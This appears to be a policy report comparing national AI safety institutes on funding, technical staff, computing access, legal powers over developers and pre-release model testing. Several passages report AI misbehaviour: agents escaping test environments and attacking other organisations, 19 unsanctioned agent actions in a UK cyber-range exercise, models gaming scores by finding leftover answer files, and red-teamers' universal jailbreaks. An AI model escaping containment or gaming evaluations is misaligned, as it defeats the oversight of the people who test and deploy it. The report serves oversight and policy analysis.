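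CFG describes the £100 million inconsistently. Its summary says the British institute has "£100 million secured until 2030", while its fuller account describes an initial investment of over £100 million and a separate commitment to maintain the yearly funding of 2024/25 until 2030. Spreading £100 million over six years gives less than £17 million a year, about a quarter of what the institute reports. Dudley-Nicholson gives the institute's yearly budget as "$120 million", presumably in Australian dollars. An American reader could easily take this for US dollars and overestimate the budget by half.

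### How far money measures capacity

CFG calls funding "a key input to talent". That is hard to dispute when an institute has to compete for engineers with the companies whose models it tests. The extreme cases support this view. The best-funded institute, for example, has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT.

The evidence is weaker for institutes with smaller budgets. By September 2024, Singapore's body had already red-teamed a frontier model. The EU AI Office had received more set-up money than Singapore's body, but more than 104 days after its launch it had still not hired a head for its AI safety unit. The American centre received $10 million for 2024/25 and has the same allocation in November 2026. Over that period it went from publishing evaluations to withholding them, and by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why. A body's work can therefore change greatly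 while its yearly budget stays the same. A very small budget is more informative, because hiring evaluators and running tests has a minimum cost, and an institute that cannot meet it will not test anything by itself.

Converting budgets to dollars makes institutes in countries with low prices look poorer than they are. At 90 rupees to the dollar, India's ₹20.46 crore is worth about $2.3 million. By common estimates, a rupee buys three or four times as much in India as its dollar value buys in the United States, so the same money could pay for local staff and offices that would cost $7 million to $9 million in the United States. But much of what a testing institute needs has an international price. Cloud computing costs roughly the same in Delhi as in London, and an engineer who can evaluate frontier models can usually find work abroad. Adjusting for local prices is therefore reasonable for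 administrators but too generous for computing, and the right figure for a whole institute is somewhere in between.

Budgets also leave out what other organisations pay for. The Australian institute will stay inside the industry department, which probably covers its offices, payroll and legal advice. The head of NIST also serves as acting director of the American centre. UK AISI lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power separately from its £66 million. Adding the two figures would be wrong because the institute shares the machines with other users and does not own them.

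Companies can also contribute. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI and Anthropic models. A comparison of public budgets would miss these credits. They also make the lab dependent on two developers. A government might accept that for biological research, but it should think carefully before relying on such credits to fund an institute that tests those developers' models.

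Budget comparisons are especially uncertain for France and Japan, where existing public bodies took on the work. An institute may have no published budget because it costs very little or because its costs are included in a larger agency's budget, and outsiders cannot tell which.

Some institutes may need less money because they do less. For example, a body that only tests how models handle its national languages can work with a handful of people and modest computing, so it would be unfair to judge it by the size of the British budget. But governments with small budgets do not always choose small missions. Australia's job advertisements, which hey.paris quotes, cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, cyber capabilities, loss of control over AI systems, information integrity and the broader risks of general-purpose AI. Split evenly, the average yearly budget of A$7.475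 million would give each of these five areas about A$1.5 million, or roughly US$1 million.

Independent senator David Pocock raised the gap with Britain and Canada at the Senate hearing. The minister, Tim Ayres, answered that the institute would be set up much like theirs, inside a government department, and would get "stronger and better over time". The comparison with Canada is fair because the two budgets are similar, but the comparison with Britain holds only for the institute's position in government. With about one-fifteenth of Britain's budget, Australia could probably examine one of the five areas properly, or follow all five mainly by reading what larger institutes publish.

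## Technical staff and access to computing power

A funded institute still needs staff who can design tests and computers to run them on before it can test models. Governments publish less about staff and computing power than about budgets, and their staff figures often count different groups of people.

### Whom to count

An institute's technical headcount is the number of people it employs to design, build, run or interpret evaluations of AI models. It is best measured in full-time equivalents, so that two half-time evaluators count as one. Total staff, which also includes policy advisers, lawyers and administrators, can be much larger. In *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (April 2026), a draft plan for strengthening Japan's institute, Japan's Cabinet Office puts UK AISI at more than 200 people in September 2025, 90 of them specialists.

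The staff total for Japan's institute, J-AISI, is small and hard to interpret. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) gives about 30 full-time and part-time staff in March 2026. The Cabinet Office counts 31, including people who also hold posts at the host agency or at RIKEN, a national research institute. The executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo (J-AISI, 2026). Twelve ministries and agencies and five technical bodies take part in the institute's work. Including their experts would give a larger total, but most of them presumably have other jobs. J-AISI calls itself "a virtual organization" and admits that its many layers of governance make it hard to act quickly.

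Secondees, who are on temporary loan from other bodies, can raise an institute's staff total without adding testers. The April plan requests 13 of them from Japanese ministries, for one or two years each. Three would help to run the organisation, one would deal with foreign institutes, five would work on guidelines, data quality and certification, three on AI security and national security, and one on surveys of how people develop and use AI. Filling all 13 posts would enlarge J-AISI by about 40 per cent but might add only two or three people who could evaluate a model, or none. J-AISI is also hiring researchers and engineers directly, so its future staff totals will be a poor guide to its testing capacity unless it counts the two groups separately.

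Headcounts do not include contractors. *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a plan from Japan's economy ministry (METI), funds companies through the institute's host agency to build test datasets and an evaluation program. Contracting out makes sense for a small institute as long as its own staff can judge the work they receive.

In the Cabinet Office's assessment, J-AISI lacked the people and money to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself as of April 2026, and so had only written guides for companies. The Cabinet Office adds that the institute published, under its own name, datasets from the National Institute of Informatics and a testing tool from the electronics company NEC. In its status report, J-AISI says "we developed" an evaluation tool, apparently the same one. If the Cabinet Office is right, Japan's entry for technical staff in April 2026 is "no".

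### What testers do

In December 2025, NIST advertised for a research scientist at the American centre (*Apply on USAJobs*). The job involves designing evaluation methods, testing AI systems in real use and building software for this work. The scientist also checks the measurement tools, such as benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and automated scoring.

Policy staff cannot do this checking. A model that fails to break into a simulated computer network may lack the skill, but the simulation may also have a fault, the software that lets the model type commands may be too limited, or the model may have refused a request that it would have accepted in other words. Scores can also be too high, for example when a model finds the answer in a file that the testers left behind. NIST lists a research post by the centre about this general kind of cheating. An evaluator can read the record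 of the run, repair the test and try again, while an official who receives only the score cannot tell that anything went wrong.

Institutes also need policy staff to negotiate access with developers and explain results to ministers, which many good evaluators would do badly. But an institute with only policy staff depends on others for every result it reports.

### The latest counts

| Body | Total staff | Technical staff | Date | Type of count | Source |
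|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | More than 200 | More than 100 | Total: September 2025; technical: July 2026 | Total second-hand; technical official | Japan's Cabinet Office, DSIT |
| European Union | More than 125 | Missing | August 2026 | Whole AI Office, second-hand | veda.ng |
| United States | About 60 | Missing | March 2026 | Second-hand estimate | J-AISI |
| Japan | About 30 | Missing | March 2026 | Official, full-time and part-time together | J-AISI |
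| Australia, Canada, France, India, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea | Missing | Missing | August 2026 | Missing | veda.ng |

The British institute is the only one with a published technical headcount. Technical staff probably make up about half of its workforce, but the share is uncertain because the figure for total staff is older than the technical count.

The size of the American centre's staff is uncertain. J-AISI put it at about 60 on 31 March 2026, without dating the estimate. A week later the Cabinet Office gave about 30, with a target of 80, and marked the information as dating from 2024. The staff may have doubled between the two estimates, but neither document confirms this, and veda.ng found no American headcount comparable with the British one. A few departures matter in a body of this size, and CNA reported in October 2026 that the administration planned to move three of the centre's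 senior officials to the White House.

For the EU AI Office, veda.ng's staff figure covers six units, only one of which deals with AI safety. That unit's size is not given. If the units were equal in size, it would have about 21 people, but there is no evidence that they are. J-AISI puts the whole office at about 60 people, which may be an older figure.

J-AISI had about 23 people according to older reports, so it has grown a little. On 19 December 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told ministers to aim for 200, to match the British institute. The April plan set lower targets of 60 people in the 2026 financial year and 100 by the 2028 financial year. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office adopted a policy in July of recruiting more people with technical expertise, but gave no number. The prime minister's target is based on the British institute's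 total staff, so Japan could reach it with secondees and administrators. A target of 100 evaluators would be closer to what makes the British institute useful.

A budget can set an upper limit on staff numbers where a headcount is missing. If an Australian employee costs A$250,000 a year including overheads, which is a guess, the institute's A$3.5 million for 2025–26 would pay for 14 people with nothing left over. The higher budgets for the following three years would pay for about 35. India and Kenya are harder to judge. The Centre for Communication Governance's *Exploring AISIs for the Global South* warns that governments there may have trouble finding or allocating resources for such bodies, but gives no staff numbers.

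### Recruitment and pay

The American job advertisement offered $120,579 to $195,200 a year and required US citizenship, which excludes many of the world's specialists. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

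Kratsios's solution is to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government. A specialist may accept lower pay for two years but not for a whole career. But these recruits take their knowledge of the tests with them when they leave, and some may expect to work next for a company whose model they are assessing. At the same hearing, Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to put the centre into law, said it would need closer to $100 million a year than the $20 million in his bill.

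The salary range also makes it uncertain how many people the centre employs directly. At the range's midpoint of about $158,000, salaries alone for 60 people would total about $9.5 million, almost all of the $10 million yearly grant. Average pay may be lower, the centre may have other money, such as the government technology loan, or some of the 60 may be on other payrolls. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites experts to join as guest researchers as well as through federal hiring, so some people who work there may not be employees.

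J-AISI blames its staffing difficulties on a worldwide shortage of AI specialists and on the limits of civil-service terms. Its guide for applicants, *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025), covers both employment and secondment. In December 2025 a committee of Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party recommended letting the institute pay more than civil-service salaries. Germany's Bitkom made the same recommendation for the German institute.

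Britain pays less than the private sector, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits its institute with bringing top technical talent into government. Other benefits of the job may partly explain this. Staff can examine models before release, and they work with people who the AI Security Institute says have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. A new institute without access to unreleased models or experienced evaluators cannot offer these benefits, so higher pay probably matters most for its first few hires.

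### Why evaluations need computing power

A model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers have to repeat each test many times. If a model's true success rate is p and testers run the task n times, the standard error of the measured rate (roughly how far it typically falls from the true rate) is √(p(1−p)/n). For a model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time, ten runs give a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points, which is almost as large as the rate itself, so the result is of little use. A hundred runs reduce the error to 3 points. Comparing models takes more runs still, with roughly 680 of each model needed to distinguish a 10 per cent success rate from a 15 per cent one at the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power.

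Test runs take longer with agents, because the model may work for hours and take hundreds of steps. Suppose an institute gives an agent 50 tasks, runs each one 100 times and pays $10 per run to use the model. The 5,000 runs would cost $50,000. Running the tests with four different set-ups, for instance with and without the developer's safeguards, would cost $200,000, about 8 per cent of the Australian institute's budget for 2025–26. Time is also short if the developer wants to release the model soon. At eight hours per run, each set of 5,000 runs takes 40,000 hours, or about 17 days with 100 agents working at once.

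Testing open-weight models also takes computing power, because an institute that wants full control of the test has to run the model itself. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, for anyone to download. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte of memory, several times what a single AI chip usually holds. Testers may also want to train the model further to see how easily a criminal could remove its safeguards, which takes more computing power than running it.

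### Kinds of access to computing power

An institute that owns its computing hardware has the most control. It can run any open model, keep its tests secret and start work without asking anyone. But it also has to pay for chips that quickly become outdated and may sit idle between major model releases.

An institute with priority on a national public supercomputer can run its tests ahead of most other users without buying hardware. How useful this is depends on how much time the institute can claim when university researchers and other agencies want the same machine.

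Cloud credits are prepaid time on a commercial provider's computers. They suit uneven demand, since an institute can rent hundreds of chips for a fortnight and then none. Once the credits run out, the institute needs more funding or another donation. Credits for a developer's models, such as those Britain's planned biosecurity lab will receive, can only be used to query those models.

The last kind is access through a developer's interface, which lets a program send questions or tasks to a model on the developer's machines. It requires little hardware and is often the only way to test a closed model, whose parameters the developer keeps secret. But the developer may be able to limit the number of runs, withdraw access or see the test questions. Seeing the questions is a particular problem for a body such as the British institute, which keeps some of its methods secret.

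An institute that wants to test the full range of advanced models needs both an interface to the closed ones and computers, whether its own, public or rented, to run the open ones.

### What each body can use

The AI Security Institute claims priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, which belongs to two programmes. The AI Research Resource provides computers for AI research, and the exascale programme is meant to give Britain a computer that can do a billion billion calculations a second. Part of this capacity exists, since DSIT reports that the Isambard-AI supercomputer was launched in Bristol in July 2025.

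The £1.5 billion is the value of the whole programmes, and it is unclear how much of them the institute can use. A 1 per cent share would be worth £15 million, nearly a quarter of the institute's yearly funding, while 10 per cent would be worth more than two years of funding. The number of chip-hours that the institute reserved and used in a given year would be more useful, but that figure is missing. Testing one model takes only a small part of such a system, so the claim of access is good evidence that the institute meets the threshold for computing power, but poor evidence of how far Britain is ahead of other countries.

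Japan is the only other country with much on record. The Cabinet Office's April assessment contrasts J-AISI with foreign institutes that have dedicated test facilities and computing power, which suggests that J-AISI had neither. RIKEN, which operates the Fugaku supercomputer, is one of J-AISI's partners, but J-AISI describes the partnership as joint research, advice and coordination, none of which guarantees time on Fugaku.

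The government has since budgeted money to address the gap. The supplementary budget for the 2025 financial year includes ¥8.8 billion to strengthen the institute (about $59 million at the plan's rate of about 150 yen to the dollar), compared with ¥380 million in the previous year's supplementary budget. This is an official one-off grant, not the doubled yearly budget that veda.ng looked for and did not find. It covers a dedicated test facility and computing, as well as guidelines for AI agents and robot-safety research at another institute. The share for computing is missing, as is a record of what J-AISI has spent. Under the April plan, an evaluation system is to be built before the evaluations begin, so Japan's entry for computing power may change within a year or two.

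The American centre's entry on computing power lacks the amount and kind. NIST lists the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, so the centre has some computing power or can rent it. The entry is missing altogether for the EU AI Office and the institutes of Australia, Canada, France, India, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

### Two hard cases for the headcount

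The American centre is a small team inside NIST, a large standards agency. A presentation of the agency's AI work, which includes research, testing and evaluation, lists the centre alongside the Information Technology Laboratory (NIST, 2026). The better rule for counting the centre's staff is to include everyone its director can assign to a test, and to record the host agency's experts separately. Counting every NIST employee who works on AI would make the centre look far bigger than it is, while counting only its own staff would leave out colleagues who could help in an emergency. This rule excludes the laboratory's staff unless NIST lends them to the centre. The same rule will apply to Germany, whose institute draws on two much larger agencies.

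The EU AI Office raises the opposite problem, because many of its staff write and apply rules. veda.ng compares all 125 of its people with only the technical staff of the British body, which it calls a "100-person lab". The British total is more than 200. The EU office was also recruiting about 40 contract staff for enforcement in August 2026. Some may be engineers who can evaluate a model and others may be lawyers who examine a developer's documents, since an enforcement office needs both. Only engineers who run evaluations themselves belong in the technical headcount, because reading a developer's test results takes technical skill but does not give the office a result of its own.

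## Legal mandates and the power to compel companies

The EU AI Office is the only institute that enforces a law against the companies whose models it evaluates. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) contrasted the office's legal powers with the British institute's lack of them. Besides power over companies, a legal mandate includes a legal basis, which is the statute or decision that created the body, and a written task. A body has power over companies if it, or the authority above it, can demand something from a developer and punish a refusal.

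An institute can have a statutory basis, a written task or power over companies without having the others. South Korea's parliament wrote an institute into law but gave it no power over companies, while the British government gave its institute a task without a statute. The legal basis mainly affects how easily a government can change or close the institute, because a minister can reverse a ministerial decision but only a parliament can repeal a statute. The mandate criterion for substantive adoption requires only a written task.

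| Body | Legal basis | Written task | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Commission decision (2024), with tasks in the AI Act | Evaluating general-purpose models, in the AI Act | Yes, since August 2026 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | Research and evaluation methods, in the act | None of its own; the science minister has some |
| Japan | Government decision (2024) | Government plans | None |
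| United Kingdom | Government decision (2023) | Ministerial statements | None |
| United States | Executive decision (2023) | Published by NIST | None |
| Germany | National Security Council decision (2026) | Scope still unsettled in 2026 | None of its own |
| France | Partnership of existing public bodies, without a legal entity of its own (2025) | Government announcement | None |
| Canada | Programme of the federal industry department (2024) | Government announcement | None |
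| Singapore | Role given to an existing research centre (2024) | Missing | None |
| Australia | Unit of the industry department (2026) | Job advertisements; no founding text on record | None |
| India | Part of the national AI programme (2025) | Missing | None |
| Kenya | Missing | Missing | Missing |

### What the EU can do to a developer

The European Commission created the AI Office within its own structure in a January 2024 decision. Under Article 88 of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the Commission has exclusive power to supervise developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and entrusts this work to the office. The office therefore has no powers of its own and acts with the Commission's.

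Developers have had duties under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2025. The non-profit Future of Life Institute lists these as keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. The act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission could not enforce any of these duties until 2 August 2026, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

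According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office normally starts with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and uses formal powers if those dialogues are not enough.

The first formal step is a request for information. Under Article 91 of the act, as published online by the European Commission, the Commission can demand the documentation a developer has to keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline, and the developer must answer.

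If the documents do not settle the matter, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92, but it must first consult a board of member states' representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, issues a warning. According to the Future of Life Institute, a simple majority of the panel can issue a warning, and the office then has two weeks to decide whether to act.

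Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out what access the Commission can demand for an evaluation. The Commission can ask for the model's weights (its trained parameters), access to the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer cannot see the testers' questions.

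Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also ask for steps to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation in a similar way.

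Article 93 provides only for requests, but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that ignores one, breaches the act, fails to supply information or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. He also gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 does not include one. He may have been thinking of the rules for providers of AI systems, for which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports the same figures.

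Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the implementing regulation lets the Commission impose interim measures before fining proceedings begin. The Commission can, for example, keep a model off the market, and it needs only a preliminary finding that the developer has infringed the act. No other institute's parent authority has a power as close to a veto over a model's release.

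### What the Commission has used so far

The EU's AI Office probably sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had reported on them by 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

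Some requests concerned the safety and security of advanced models, including external evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that, according to Mondaq, had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The office titled the letters "Simple request for information", which may mislead some recipients. Companies can lawfully ignore a "simple" request about an AI system, but Article 91 requires model developers to reply.

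In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments over the summer and attacked other organisations. The companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

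A case against the two companies would raise the question of whether the act covers the agents' escape, which happened during testing. The act exempts some research and development before a product goes on sale, but Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that arise during development. If the exemption overrides Article 55, the Commission will have much less power over models in the laboratory than over those on the market.

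By December 2026, the only formal power the Commission had publicly used against developers was requesting information. No evaluation under Article 92, measure under Article 93 or fine was on record. However, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

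### South Korea and Japan

South Korea is the only country in the table whose law names its institute. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 12 allows the science minister to operate an AI safety research institute. Its tasks are to analyse risks, study policy, research evaluation methods, work on safety technology and standards, and cooperate with foreign bodies. It also supports the duties in Article 32, under which developers of the largest systems must identify and reduce risks.

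The act gives the Korean institute a firmer basis than most others have, but it permits rather than requires the minister to run an institute. A future minister could presumably let it lapse without asking parliament. The listed tasks also do not expressly include testing particular models. The institute can do so as part of its research on methods, but how often it does depends on the minister and the companies.

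In South Korea, the minister holds the powers over companies, and can demand documents, send officials to investigate and order a company to stop or correct a breach. The highest fine is 30 million won, or about US$20,000 at a rounded rate of 1,500 won to the dollar. The EU's maximum is hundreds of times higher, even for the smallest developer. A large American company could easily pay the Korean fine, so its compliance with the minister's orders depends more on its wish to stay on good terms with the government.

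Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, more than a year after J-AISI was set up, but the act does not mention the institute. It set up a headquarters of ministers under the prime minister and requires the government to adopt a basic plan for AI. The government can look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights and can give companies guidance and advice. Companies must cooperate with the government's measures, but the act sets no penalty for those that do not.

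J-AISI benefits from the act only indirectly, through the basic plan and its policy of recruiting more technical staff. A cabinet can rewrite the plan, so J-AISI's position depends on each government's priorities. So far this has helped J-AISI, since the government that adopted the plan also gave the institute a much larger budget.

### The British institute and the centre of government

In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give the AI Security Institute binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that the institute was committed to research into the most serious risks, and that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". She neither promised nor ruled out binding functions for the institute (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

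Under regulation at the point of use, a medical regulator oversees AI in hospitals and a financial regulator oversees AI in banks. This works reasonably well for finished products. It leaves a gap for a general-purpose model that a company has built but nobody yet uses, which is when the institute most wants to examine it. No British regulator has a general power to demand such a model.

In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT, the department that had hosted the institute, and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Ministers could do this without legislation because the institute had no statutory basis. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned the Lords that such reorganisations take 12 months, the equivalent of "three generations of frontier AI models".

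Moving from a science department to an office close to the prime minister probably increases the institute's influence. It got its first promises of access through a prime minister's dealings with the companies, and developers may find it harder to refuse an office with that connection. But an institute that depends on the prime minister's interest can lose its influence when the prime minister changes, and it still has no legal power to make developers cooperate.

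### The American bill

The US Commerce Department set up its institute within NIST after a 2023 presidential order. The next administration renamed it and added defending American companies against foreign regulation to its tasks, both without new legislation. Congress has funded the institute, which recognises its existence for a year at a time but does not establish it in law.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Jay Obernolte's bill to do so. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte offered amendments to raise the sum to $100 million and to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right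 numbers.

The bill would give the centre a more permanent basis and a new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, but Roll Call's account of it includes no power to compel developers to hand over models. Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a broader draft that would put the centre into law, add provisions on the safety of frontier models and override many state AI laws. That draft could affect companies more, but it is more contentious because it would override state laws.

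After the committee vote, the bill still needed the approval of the full House and the Senate. In July, Obernolte was still arguing over the amount of money. Information on the bill's progress since then is missing.

### National institutes inside the EU

France and Germany have less legal freedom than the other governments because the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise model developers under it, so neither country can give its institute that role. The Future of Life Institute explains that a national authority that checks AI products on the market can ask the Commission to use its powers. The German and French institutes could help such an authority with technical evidence, but they need the developer's agreement or an arrangement with the Commission to access a model directly.

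### Power or trust

veda.ng sorts the institutes' work into measuring, setting standards and enforcing, and argues that only enforcement "changes a lab's week". Officials at an advisory institute could reply that trust wins them more access, and sooner. By June 2024 the British institute had tested five models, according to Mohanty and Bharadwaj, more than two years before the Commission could demand a single one. A company also has less reason to hide an unsolved problem from a body that cannot fine it. The AI Office seems to accept part of this argument, since it prefers dialogue to formal requests.

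Trust works only with companies willing to cooperate. The Commission sent its August requests on training data to more than 30 developers that had stayed out of its dialogues. A purely advisory institute could have done little except ask them again. Even a developer that cooperates under a voluntary agreement can decide which model to share and when to stop. Legal powers are therefore most useful with companies that don't cooperate, which may include some whose models most need examining.

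A statute does not ensure that an institute will last. It would make it harder to rename the American centre or change its tasks, but it would not guarantee the centre's funding, and the Korean act lets the minister decide whether the institute exists. The British institute has no statute and has had the largest budget of any institute. In practice, an institute's main protection is probably a government that wants its results, and a statute mainly helps when the government does not want them.

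A legal power to test models can also be symbolic if there are too few people to do the testing. In May 2026 Christoph described the unit responsible for models with systemic risk as small, and said even fewer outsiders were qualified to evaluate frontier models. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. By veda.ng's count, the whole AI Office had fewer staff than that in August 2026.

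The Commission can fill part of the gap with outside experts. It has a scientific panel of 60 and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. But it must weigh any contracts an expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This protects the evaluation's independence and probably excludes some of the people who know the models best. If outsiders did all the testing, the Commission would have legal authority over the evaluation but depend on others for the technical capacity to carry it out.

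The unused powers may already be having an effect. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. The Commission fined nobody in the first year of proceedings, but he argues that other platforms took the law more seriously once they saw it investigating. AI developers, who have to answer the office's questions whether or not it ever tests a model, could respond the same way. Speed may be a bigger problem. If Tarassenko is right about three generations of models a year, a 12-month investigation would end with findings about a model that its developer had already replaced.

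## Testing of models before release

A voluntary test can be much quicker than a legal investigation because the developer can share a model before releasing it. Testing before release is the work that the name "AI safety institute" most directly implies. It is harder to document than a budget or a statute because developers and governments both have reasons to keep it confidential.

### How a test runs

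A test begins with an agreement between the institute and the developer, which is voluntary in Britain and the United States. The American agreements are memorandums of understanding, which usually record both sides' intentions without binding them as a contract would. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the agreements the Commerce Department announced in May 2026 allow its centre to evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and do related research.

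The developer then gives the testers an early version of the model. This may differ from the version customers use, since developers often keep adjusting a model's behaviour and safeguards until launch. Testers need the filters that block dangerous requests turned off when they measure what the model can do, and turned on when they measure how well the filters work. In one cyber test that OpenAI has described, UK AISI turned off the model's cyber classifiers, which filter requests for help with an attack. It also gave the agents live internet access to make the conditions closer to a human attacker's.

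Evaluators usually divide the work by type of risk. For cybersecurity, UK AISI uses cyber ranges (simulated computer networks) and sets an agent challenges such as finding a protected piece of data. For biology and chemistry, it compares models with PhD-level researchers on knowledge tests and checks whether they help non-experts with laboratory work. To test safeguards, its red-teamers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. Finding one took them minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one, according to DSIT's December 2025 press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

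The testers then report to the developer and may suggest changes. The developer decides whether to fix a problem, delay the model or release it as it is.

Publishing the results is the last step and is optional. In January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models the institute is testing, because of commercial and security sensitivities, but that the institute aims to publish results where it can (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Results can also reach the public indirectly. The December 2025 report pooled two years of the institute's tests, and developers sometimes include outside testers' findings in a system card, the document they publish with a new model.

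Giving testers access to an unreleased model creates risks. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on workshops about these risks. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* reports that developers have no standard procedures for monitoring or revoking access, so testers may keep their access long after they finish. A developer may therefore have good reason to refuse a new institute with no record of keeping models secure.

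### Other kinds of test

After a model's release, testers often need no agreement with the developer, and they see the final safeguards, which an early version may lack. A developer that runs the model on its own machines can still correct faults that the tests reveal.

Developers lose control of open-weight models once people have copied the parameters. A British parliamentary committee heard that some models cannot reliably be recalled after wide distribution, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Testing before release would therefore be most valuable for these models. Yet TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reports that the review process the Trump administration prepared in August 2026 covers only "closed" models. Institutes usually examine an open model only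 after its release.

Institutes also test their own methods. UK AISI, for example, compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. If the runs were spread evenly, each model had fewer than nine on each range. That may be enough to reveal a faulty range but is too few to estimate a success rate precisely.

In the exercise, the agents were supposed to attack only the simulated networks, but the institute identified 19 events of unsanctioned behaviour. OpenAI attributes two of them to its GPT-5.6 Sol model and the rest to models from another developer. On 1 October 2026, UK AISI (2026) published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work still to do. Testing agents requires secure facilities as well as good evaluators, which raises the cost for a small institute.

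### The British record

Ministers usually sum up the British record by saying that the institute has tested over 30 models since November 2023. Narayan gave Parliament this figure on 28 October 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He repeated it on 28 April 2026, and DSIT was still using it in July. The institute tested new models during those nine months, so "over 30" is a minimum that ministers have not updated. The figure also combines tests before and after release, so it doesn't show how many models were tested before release.

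UK AISI reports that in its first year it published results for four large language models and conducted several pre-deployment tests. In late 2024 it worked with its American counterpart to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. These joint tests are strong evidence that both institutes had early access to models at the time, but weak evidence about their current access.

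In April 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told business leaders in a letter that it was "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed" (Computer Weekly, *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*). Two weeks later she said that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). One possible reason is that few of them could have run such a test themselves.

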